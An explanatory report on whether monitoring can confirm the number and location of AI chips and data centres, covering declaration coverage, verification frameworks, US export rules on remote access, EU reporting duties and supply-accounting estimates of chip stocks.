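# Verifying declared AI compute: whether monitoring can confirm where AI chips, data centres and deployments are

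## What is declared, what is monitored and what can be enforced

Verifying AI compute, or computing power, means checking whether the AI chips that a state or company reports are where it says they are, and whether it has others that it did not report. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements to limit or oversee the development of advanced AI. Such an agreement would normally start with a declaration in which each party lists its chips, the buildings that house them and perhaps the places where it runs its models. Inspectors would then compare the list with what they can observe. However, they could confirm every address and chip count on the list and still know nothing about chips in a building that the party left off.

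### Why chips, and how to count them

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or a GPU, is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Operators mount the chips in servers, link the servers with a fast network to form a cluster, and house the cluster in a data centre, a building with enough power and cooling to run it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which classifies ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, equates a 10-megawatt facility with roughly 10,000 H100s, or about a kilowatt per chip. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of its 2024 paper on verification recommends tracking chips first and data centres second, because many data centres contain few or no AI chips and because the chips come from a very narrow supply chain.

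The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, summarises the case for using chips to oversee AI development. Frontier AI needs compute, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are physically conspicuous, and compute can be measured. A seller can withhold chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so a tracking system would need the cooperation of only a few firms.

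These are good reasons, but they prove less than they may seem to. MIRI calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and notes that most chips used to run models can also train them. Confirming a chip's location therefore doesn't show what it is being used for.

A bare count of chips would mislead, because chips differ so much in performance. US export rules therefore use total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. The H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak:

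TPP ≈ 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

For Nvidia's older A100, the same calculation gives 312 × 16, or about 5,000. Analysts often express computing performance in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance. An A100 counts as about 0.32 of an H100, so a party with 100,000 of each has 200,000 chips but only about 132,000 H100-equivalents. TPP and H100-equivalents both ignore memory and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but considerably more memory, which makes it better for many jobs.

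### Three fractions with one denominator

Suppose a hypothetical party declares 500,000 AI chips at 20 sites, with 25,000 chips at each. For simplicity, all of them are H100s, so the number of chips equals the number of H100-equivalents.

The declaration is *correct* if what it states is true and *complete* if it leaves nothing out. Nuclear inspectors use the same terms. If inspectors find 20,000 chips at a site declared to hold 25,000, the declaration is incorrect. If the party runs another site besides the 20 it listed, the declaration is incomplete. One failure can be evidence of the other, since the 5,000 missing chips may well be at the unlisted site. But visits to the listed sites mostly test correctness, and even repeated visits cannot rule out an unlisted site.

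To say anything about completeness, someone needs an independent estimate of how many chips the party ought to have. Call that estimate *T*. It covers all the chips to which the rules apply, declared or not, and it serves as the denominator of three fractions:

- **Declared coverage** is the number of chips declared, divided by *T*.
- **Monitored coverage** is the number of chips whose presence or location someone other than the declarer has checked, divided by *T*.
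- **Enforceable coverage** is the number of chips to which some authority can lawfully compel access, and for which it can impose consequences, divided by *T*.

Suppose that the best outside estimate for the invented party is 625,000 chips. Inspectors have counted 200,000 chips at eight of the sites. Fifteen sites, with 375,000 chips, are on the party's own territory, where a regulator can demand entry and penalise the operator. The other five are in a country whose law gives no one those powers. The middle row of the table shows the result, and the rows around it show how the result changes if the estimate is wrong.

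| Estimated total (*T*) | Declared coverage | Monitored coverage | Enforceable coverage | Chips unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550,000 | 91% | 36% | 68% | 50,000 |
| 625,000 | 80% | 32% | 60% | 125,000 |
| 800,000 | 63% | 25% | 47% | 300,000 |

The party, its sites and all three estimates are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real cases. The declaration is the same in every row, but the number of chips unaccounted for grows sixfold. Each fraction can be no more certain than the estimate it is based on.

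The declared, monitored and enforceable fractions are not simply subsets of one another. A satellite may reveal a site that the party never declared, which raises monitored coverage but not declared coverage. Inspectors may count chips abroad with the operator's permission but have no right to return if the operator refuses. The regulator has legal authority over hidden chips on the party's own soil, but it can do little with its power to enter until it learns where they are, so the table counts only known sites as enforceable.

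Declared coverage is also the easiest of the three to inflate. A party that has moved 50,000 chips elsewhere can keep listing them at their old address without lowering its declared coverage, and only a check by someone else would expose this. A high declared figure is therefore weak evidence of where the chips are when the monitored figure is low.

Public data already show a similar split. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on the research organisation Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to an owning company. The facilities that Epoch had identified held only 15 per cent of the stock. These figures do not strictly measure declared and monitored coverage, since nobody had declared anything. Epoch was also looking only for large facilities, so a more thorough search would presumably raise the 15 per cent, though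 it is unclear by how much.

### Declared and undeclared uses

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, sets out one of the more detailed frameworks in the field. Under this framework, a verifier must establish that declared (self-reported) uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses.

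Each half contains two subgoals. On the declared side, the verifier checks that models and their outputs were produced as the party claims (1A), and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require, such as passing a safety test (1B). On the undeclared side, the verifier checks that the party has accounted for the use of its known data centres (2A), and that nobody is hiding other data centres or large scattered collections of chips (2B).

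The invented party could cheat on 2A without moving any chips. Site 7 might hold exactly the 25,000 chips on the list while the party uses them for a secret training run at night, and counting the chips would not reveal it. Cheating on 2B would require the twenty-first site. Checks on chip location mostly help verify 2B, but they are also necessary for 2A, because a verifier cannot account for the work of chips it has not found.

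Baker and colleagues argue that a verification regime is only as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a party bent on cheating will pick the route on which it is least likely to be caught. If a regime would catch violations of three subgoals 90% of the time but violations of the fourth only 20% of the time, a competent cheater has a 20% chance of being caught, and further spending on the other three subgoals doesn't raise it. They concede that this rule of thumb ignores a party that cheats a little on several subgoals at once, for instance by combining some unreported use of declared sites with a modest hidden site. The chance of detecting such a party could be even lower.

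Baker and colleagues consider only "large-scale" compute, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Even a declaration with a high coverage fraction can omit that much. If a declaration of 500,000 chips is 99 per cent complete, it omits about 5,000 chips, enough to count as large-scale on this definition. An estimate of *T* is unlikely to be precise enough to reveal the omission.

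Whether those 5,000 chips matter depends on the rule. Baker and colleagues suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical, because frontier development was already near that scale in early 2025. Under such a threshold, the omission would be almost harmless. Koopmanschap and Barten are more wary of high thresholds, because the compute needed for a dangerous capability may fall over time. A percentage that satisfies everyone when an agreement is signed could then become inadequate a few years later, even if the party's behaviour doesn't change.

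Both papers largely leave the law aside. Baker and colleagues treat verification as complete once it has identified a non-compliant party, which somebody else must then penalise or stop. They cite the nuclear precedent, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Enforceable coverage therefore needs its own fraction, because a regime could monitor every chip in the world and still have no means of acting on what the monitoring found.

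### What exists today

As of early December 2026, no agreement in force appears to require any state to declare its AI chips or data centres to another state or an international body. Many proposals exist (Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight), but governments have been negotiating about other things.

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year their presidents affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which predates the latest summits, describes the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding the two countries had reached on AI. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

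Talks resumed in September 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to produce the incident channel and an exchange of practices for testing models before release and keeping human judgment in command. He did not mention counting chips in the remarks reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

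The two presidents met again in Shenzhen the following week. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks include this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of what these would contain, when negotiations would take place or how they would apply.

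The guardrails could in principle grow to include declarations, but there is little reason to expect this soon. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations judged the September results to be perhaps close to the most that the relationship could bear. In the same article, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that for the incident channel, both governments would first need domestic systems that require their own companies to report. Declaring compute must require similar systems, since a government cannot declare chips that it does not know about.

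Two other recent agreements do not appear to require states to declare compute. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India, the UK and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which The National covers in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). According to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*, the signatories agreed to strengthen safeguards against theft and illicit transfer and to set up working groups. Neither report describes any duty to declare compute. The White House accord with six technology companies requires them to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 to examine the safety of their models, according to Mediafax's report on the accord's new deadlines, *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. The accord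 places no obligations on states.

### Export controls as the nearest test

There is no treaty, so the best evidence comes from US export controls, which require a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. An exporter or buyer states where the chips will go and who will use them, and US officials then try to learn whether this stayed true. Moving chips from their declared place or user to an undeclared or forbidden one is called *diversion*. Officials then face much the same problem as the inspector with a flawless list, because the declaration doesn't show where the diverted chips went.

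In November, Business Today reported that Trump had ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia chips to China, the third such order of the year. TechRadar reports that the Commerce Department has also added restrictions on access to advanced chips through data centres outside China, because Chinese organisations could rent capacity there without buying restricted hardware. When capacity is rented this way, every chip may be where its owner declared it even though the user is undeclared.

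Export controls nevertheless differ from a treaty in ways that affect what one can learn from them. China has not accepted the US rules and has no duty to declare anything to the United States, so officials must work from the records of sellers and intermediaries. The controls leave out chips that China designs and makes itself, which a treaty would have to include in *T*. Scrutiny under the controls also runs only one way, whereas a treaty would require the United States to list its own sites too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects resistance to such disclosure, because even basic facts about location and capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information.

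These differences could make hidden chips either harder or easier to find under a treaty. Most smugglers are companies and brokers working for profit, while a state that broke a treaty could use its own land, power grid and security services, and would probably hide chips better. But a treaty could give inspectors the right to enter sites outside the United States, which US law alone cannot do, and a refusal to admit them would itself be a warning. Smuggling cases are therefore better evidence of how chips go missing and which records fail to show it than of how often the parties to a treaty would cheat.

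## What operators and states have to report

Governments already require some operators and chip sellers to report facts about their hardware, so a declaration under a treaty would have partial precedents. Export officials want to know who receives and uses a chip. Energy officials collect figures on the electricity a building draws, and AI regulators collect figures on the computation that went into a model. Comparing these duties requires knowing who reports to whom, how large a holding must be before the duty applies, what the report must include, how often it is due, and whether anyone checks it.

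Suppose a party declares 25,000 H100s at Site 7, and the site's operator then moves 5,000 of them to an undeclared building. A useful reporting duty would force the operator either to disclose the move or to make a false statement that someone could later catch.

### The US rule on remote access

The newest of these duties took effect on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, published an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips. An interim final rule binds companies at once, but BIS is accepting comments on this one until January. The rule does not define remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, usually by renting it.

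Renting had been a gap in the controls. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself is located. BIS restated this requirement in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But BIS had also advised, as WilmerHale point out, that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The new rule is meant to close this gap (BIS, 2026).

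The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips and servers if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that they are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Aggregate TPP, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), is the sum of the TPP of all the covered chips in a group. An H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16, so the threshold in H100s is:

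12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 758

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's rounder figure for the threshold, about 750 H100s or H200s. For A100s, the threshold would be about 2,400 chips.

The threshold of 12 million TPP applies to the compute that restricted companies receive, whatever the size of the data centre. Site 7 has about 396 million TPP, so its operator could rent 3 per cent of the site to a Chinese customer without anyone needing a licence. TPP measures speed rather than total work. Renting 700 H100s for a year provides as much computation as renting 1,400 for six months, but only the second exceeds the threshold.

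It is less clear whose compute counts towards the total. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as compute provided to a single company, and advises operators to track the amount they allocate to each customer group. Legal 500 refers to "companies" in the plural, which suggests that their compute is added together. If each company has its own allowance, ten unrelated Chinese customers could rent 700 H100s each at Site 7, or 7,000 in all, without a licence.

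An operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings, because the rule adds up compute across "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites whose network connections let them operate as one pool. However, a customer might rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators, and each operator would see only its own 700. If the customer then joined the five sites for a single job, they might well count as linked, but the operators would not necessarily know.

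The rule also covers some customers outside restricted countries. A Singapore subsidiary whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China counts as a Chinese company. An independent firm is in effect treated the same way if it trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training or supplies a Chinese company with models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that suppliers and operators may have to demand information about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to it.

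BIS says an older control already applied where a restricted company bought the chips or was the main remote user, using more than 50 per cent of a data centre's compute. The two tests cover different arrangements. A Chinese company that used 300 of the 500 H100s in a small data centre would come under the older control only. One that used 2,500 of the 25,000 at Site 7, a tenth of the total, would come under the new one.

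### What reaches BIS, and what stays in a file

Much of the information the rule generates does not routinely go to BIS. A supplier must find out what checks the foreign data centre makes on its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. It must keep records of this and be able to produce them. If the data centre can't or won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

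This presumption gives an operator that wants more chips a strong reason to answer. But a record in a supplier's file is much less useful to a verifier than a report, because officials see the record only if they ask for it, and they have to know whom to ask. The supplier is also relying on what the operator has told it.

An overseas data centre that starts providing more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies after delivery needs its own authorisation, even if it had no part in the original shipment. Chips that were already in a building before the change can therefore become subject to a new requirement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient in writing about this requirement and keep a record of the warning.

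The new end-use control, though, applies when there is a change in who uses the chips or for what. US export rules define an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. If the operator of Site 7 moved 5,000 chips across town and kept using them for the same customers, the control would not obviously require it to tell anyone, although a licence for those particular chips might forbid the move.

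The rule does create one regular report. Shipments of covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if someone reports the transaction. Katten's article assigns this duty to the recipients in its list of key points, but to the exporter in its fuller account. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also refers to reporting by the exporter, re-exporter or transferor. The report is due by the first business day of the month after the transaction and identifies the parties and their ultimate parents, among other details. Malaysia plans a disclosure duty of its own, covering data centres' GPU imports and power use.

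These monthly reports should help in estimating how many chips have entered the five countries, but they record deliveries rather than current holdings. A chip that an exporter ships to Johor in December appears in the January report, and nothing in the published summaries suggests that it will appear again. If the owner moves the chip in March, the January report will no longer show where it is.

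The rule's clearest requirement to report customers' compute applies to a use that it largely exempts. Data centres may provide compute to restricted companies for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, so long as the systems generate no new content. Anyone using this exemption must send BIS the company's name, the aggregate TPP provided and an account of the checks performed. BIS therefore receives a compute figure for a Chinese retailer's product recommendations, but may receive none for a Chinese laboratory that rents 700 H100s to train a language model. Katten warn that the exemption is uncertain, because the rule's preamble indicates that operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

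Operators that already provide more than the threshold to restricted companies also have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for this grace period. The applications could give BIS its first systematic view of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, but they would cover only operators that know they exceed the threshold and choose to apply.

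Even with full compliance, the rule would tell BIS about only some of the world's chips. It leaves out China's own chips, and also those that an American company buys and installs in the United States, since these are not exports. For the chips it does cover, the threshold is fairly low, as 758 H100s is well below what Baker and colleagues count as large-scale compute.

### The inventory that BIS gave up

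The November rule also abolished a programme that would have given BIS better records. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had created the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation, which took effect in October 2024. Under the general Validated End-User scheme, BIS vets a foreign company once, and exporters can then supply it without applying for a licence for each shipment. The new authorisation extended this to data centres. Participation was voluntary, and reporting was a condition of easier access to chips.

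Approved data centres had to report to BIS twice a year. Their reports included the current inventory of eligible items received, the dates they arrived and who received them (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Companies that re-exported chips to an approved centre also had to report twice a year, giving the centre's name and address, the intermediaries, the destination, and the quantity and value of the goods.

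BIS could check the two sets of reports against each other. If re-exporters reported sending 25,000 chips to Site 7 and the operator's inventory listed 20,000, BIS would know without visiting the site that one of the figures was wrong or that some chips were still in transit. The 5,000 chips that left Site 7 would have been harder to detect, since the operator could have kept listing them. But it would then have been making a specific false statement to BIS every six months, which a single count of the site could have exposed. The monthly reports under the new rule contain only the suppliers' figures.

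According to a CustomsMobile copy of the regulations as they stood in August 2026, applicants to the programme also needed a record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards for large data centres, or a credible plan to meet them. They could not have ties to military or military-intelligence users. Members of the wider Validated End-User scheme must also accept on-site reviews by US officials, which most reporting duties do not require.

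The inventory report is the best model in recent US regulation for what a data centre could declare, though its value was limited. A voluntary programme attracts operators that expect to pass the vetting, and these are presumably not the ones most likely to divert chips. The inventory would also have covered only eligible items at approved centres, so any estimate of a country's total would have needed another source. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the Biden administration's rule of January 2025, revised the authorisation as part of a much larger system of country tiers and licences. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and the November rule removed both the framework and the authorisation.

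### Terms attached to particular deals

Some reporting duties apply only to particular sales. A January 2026 rule on exports of H200-class chips to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the chips' final recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. It also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to US customers for use in the United States. To show compliance with the cap, an exporter would presumably have to give BIS its sales figures for both markets. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must list intended remote users who are located, or have an ultimate parent, in China, Russia and several other countries. If that summary is right, the January rule gives BIS customers' names before the sale, which it does not routinely get under the November rule.

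The deals with Gulf states involve far more chips than most licences, and much less about them is public. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports to two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each may receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that it meets strict security and reporting requirements. The department did not say in its announcement what the companies must report, how often, or whether US officials may count the chips.

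BIS announced in July 2026 that it was easing export controls for the Emirates. Holland & Knight read the November rule as requiring a licence for chips going there unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities, whereas Katten and Morrison Foerster name only the other five countries as new licence destinations. Preapproval could resemble the abolished Validated End-User programme, with vetting in advance and inventories afterwards, or it could involve much lighter reporting. An outsider can't tell which, and so can't treat "reporting requirements" as evidence that anyone is tracking individual chips in the Gulf.

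### Reporting at home

The United States came closest to requiring declarations from its own companies in 2024. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. In September 2024 BIS proposed quarterly reports from any US company that had, or planned to acquire within six months, a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI. At the H100's 16-bit speed, this comes to:

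10²⁰ ÷ (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 H100s

Each of the invented party's 20 sites has a quarter of that. Unless fast links joined several of them into one cluster, the party would not have had to report any of them, although together they hold 500,000 chips. The proposal never took effect. President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025, and BIS dropped the proposal.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill now before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act. It would require any AI data centre, or connected group of them, above 50 megawatts to report its environmental impacts each year to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information, and could fine an operator whose report was more than six months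 late. At about a kilowatt per chip, 50 megawatts would power roughly 50,000 H100s. The bill would not require a chip count, but a public list of large AI sites and their operators would be a good starting point for one.

### Power and training compute in the European Union

The EU already has a duty of this kind, with a threshold a hundred times lower. Its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres to report every year if their installed IT power demand is at least 500 kilowatts, enough for roughly 500 H100s. A delegated regulation of 2024 set up a European database for the reports and specified their contents. Reports must include the data centre's owner and operator, location, installed IT power, energy and water consumption, and measures of server and storage capacity, but not the number or type of AI chips. The Commission publishes only aggregate results and keeps the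 figures for individual sites confidential. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

If Site 7 were in the EU, its entry in the database would show about 25 megawatts of installed power. After the 5,000 chips left, its energy use should fall by about a fifth. An official who noticed the drop could not easily tell whether chips had been removed or just used less that year, and the operator could hide the drop by filling the empty racks with other equipment. The new building would draw about 5 megawatts and would also have to report, so an honest operator would disclose both sites. A dishonest operator would not register the second, or its government might claim the defence exemption. Energy reports are therefore better for describing known sites than for finding hidden ones, but they do cover ordinary commercial data centres that no export official would hear about.

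The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, addresses compute through its rules on models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. Developers must also keep technical documentation that includes the computational resources used in training, the training time and the energy consumed, and provide it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

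From these figures one can work out roughly how many chips a developer used. Suppose that training took 5 × 10²⁵ operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and that the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, which is an assumption:

5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 14,600 H100s

However, the Act's list of required documentation doesn't include where those chips were, so a developer could comply fully and leave a verifier with a good estimate of a cluster's size but not its location. Someone renting chips could also train a fairly large model without crossing either the European or the American threshold. At the same 40 per cent utilisation, a customer with 758 H100s, the most that the US rule allows without a licence, would need almost 13 months to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

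### What draft treaties would add

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that MIRI researchers published in November 2025, has the most demanding declaration clause. It would require the parties to keep every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility that is open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary eight-chip servers. The table compares this threshold with the others, converting those stated in power at one kilowatt per chip.

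| Reporting duty | Status in December 2026 | Threshold in H100s | Facts about the hardware | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | Proposal | 16 | Facilities holding covered clusters | Continuing |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | In force | About 500 | Location, power, energy use | Yearly |
| Data Center Validated End-User | Rescinded | None; voluntary | Inventory, dates received, recipients | Twice a year |
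| US bill on environmental impacts | Pending | About 50,000 | Environmental impacts | Yearly |
| US proposal of 2024 | Abandoned | About 101,000 | Clusters held or planned | Quarterly |

The table omits the November 2026 rule because its threshold of 758 H100s triggers a licence requirement rather than a report. The rule's monthly reports have no comparable threshold because they depend on where a shipment is going and who receives it.

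The thresholds in the table differ by a factor of more than 6,000 because the proposals have different purposes. MIRI's draft is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, including research that needs little hardware, so it has to cover small clusters. Baker and colleagues are concerned with frontier-scale projects, so they can consider a far higher threshold. The choice of threshold also changes the estimated total, *T*. A threshold of 16 brings in university departments and small companies, whose chips are much harder to estimate than those of a few cloud providers. The lower threshold lets fewer chips legally go unreported, but it probably also makes every coverage fraction less certain.

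A verifier who could read every report due under the public rules now in force would still be missing several facts:

- The number of AI chips of each type now at each site. The abolished US inventory came closest to supplying this, and only for approved centres.
- Serial numbers tied to an address. Without them, an operator can show inspectors the same 5,000 chips at Site 7 on Monday and at Site 8 on Thursday.
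- Later moves, resales and retirements. Export reports cover the delivery, and a change of building need not produce any new report.
- Chips in storage. They draw no power, so they leave no trace in energy reports, but an operator could install them within weeks.
- A company's total holdings in all countries, including the United States, and from all chipmakers.
- The network links between sites, which determine whether 20 buildings can work on one training run.
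- The compute that each customer uses, including customers below the licensing threshold.

Individual licences and the Gulf approvals may require some of this information, but their terms are mostly confidential, and no public rule obliges the US government to share what it learns with an international inspector. Operators presumably already keep most of this information for insurance, repairs and billing, so collecting it would probably be easier than agreeing on who may see it.

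## Estimating how many AI chips there should be

*Supply accounting* is a way to estimate *T*, the total stock on which every coverage fraction depends, from the records of chipmakers, sellers, customs offices and recyclers. The verifier starts with the chips that the party held at some earlier date, adds those it has since made or received, and subtracts those that have left:

expected stock = opening stock + chips made or received − chips exported − chips retired

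A verifier can also start from world production and subtract the chips that went to everyone else. Either way, the expected stock minus the declared stock is the number of chips unaccounted for.

Nuclear inspectors do the same sum for uranium and plutonium. They call the result *material unaccounted for*, or MUF, and calculate it for the period between two stocktakings:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 40, ships 30 and has 108 at the final count, its MUF is 2 kilograms.

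A plant that handles powders or liquids rarely gets a MUF of exactly zero, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors can count sealed fuel assemblies one by one, however, so the MUF should be zero and any other result needs investigating. Chips are also countable items with serial numbers, so with complete records their gap should be zero too. But outsiders usually have to infer deliveries from revenue and trade data, so their errors are more like those of the powder plant.

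The closing figures also differ, because PE is a physical inventory, whereas a declaration is only a statement until someone counts the chips. The gap could therefore be zero even if some of the chips the party lists are missing.

### Counting chips near the factory

Supply accounting suits AI chips because their supply chain is narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. TSMC also dominates CoWoS, the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a covert factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide.

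Each stage of production limits how many chips can exist. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so 8 million gigabytes is enough for at most 100,000 H100s. If a chipmaker bought that much memory and reported making only 80,000 H100s, a verifier could ask what happened to the other 1.6 million gigabytes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) launched a public estimate of how much memory and other components the leading chip designers use. Epoch AI compares the results with analysts' estimates of supply to check its separate count of finished chips.

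MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises tracking chips before data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread a training run across many inconspicuous sites. However, tracking from the factory covers only new chips. Verifiers would first have to locate existing chips through declarations and inspections, and then monitor them.

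### What Epoch AI counts

The most detailed public count of AI chips is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that covers the main designers, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most of these companies do not publish how many chips they sell. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI takes the AI hardware revenue the company reports each quarter, splits it between chip models, and divides each part by an estimated average price.

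Estimates of chip numbers based on revenue are very uncertain because they depend on the assumed price per chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) had earned about $126 billion by October 2025. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or about 5 million at $25,000. The difference of about 800,000 chips is larger than the invented party's whole declaration.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has provided a rare check on the method. He disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, not counting China. His Blackwell figure counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip package separately, so it corresponds to 3 million packages. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8 per cent too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell packages, about 15 per cent too low. Honest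 counts of the same Blackwell chips could therefore differ by a factor of two, depending on whether they count packages or pieces of silicon.

In most of the sales database's 90 per cent intervals, the top is about twice the bottom. Estimates for a single company can be much narrower. CoreWeave, a cloud provider that specialises in AI, has told investors how many GPUs it runs and how much power its data centres have. Epoch AI estimates from these disclosures that CoreWeave owned about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 507,000 to 534,000. The estimate is this precise because it relies on CoreWeave's own statements. A verifier who used those statements to check a declaration by CoreWeave would be comparing two statements by the same company, so the check wouldn't provide independent evidence. It would still be worth doing, because misleading investors has legal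 consequences.

Koopmanschap and Barten cited a world total of 20.2 million chips in July 2026, but that figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents. In a changelog entry for April, Epoch AI (2026) describes about 1 million H100-equivalents as around 5 per cent of its total, which implies a total near 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips must be much lower, since Epoch AI treats 100,000 Blackwells at a site in Texas as about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

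The total is also out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists an update to the sales data on 24 November 2026 and an October analysis which found that the computing power sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months. If the 20.2 million figure is for the end of 2025, like other figures from that edition, and the stock has grown as fast as sales, the total would have reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026.

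### From an owner to a place

Of the 4.5 million that Epoch AI had not traced to a named company, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI's attribution of the other 15.7 million to named companies is also an estimate, because nobody followed individual chips. Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides this half between Microsoft, Meta and the others using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending, then converts the revenue shares into chips.

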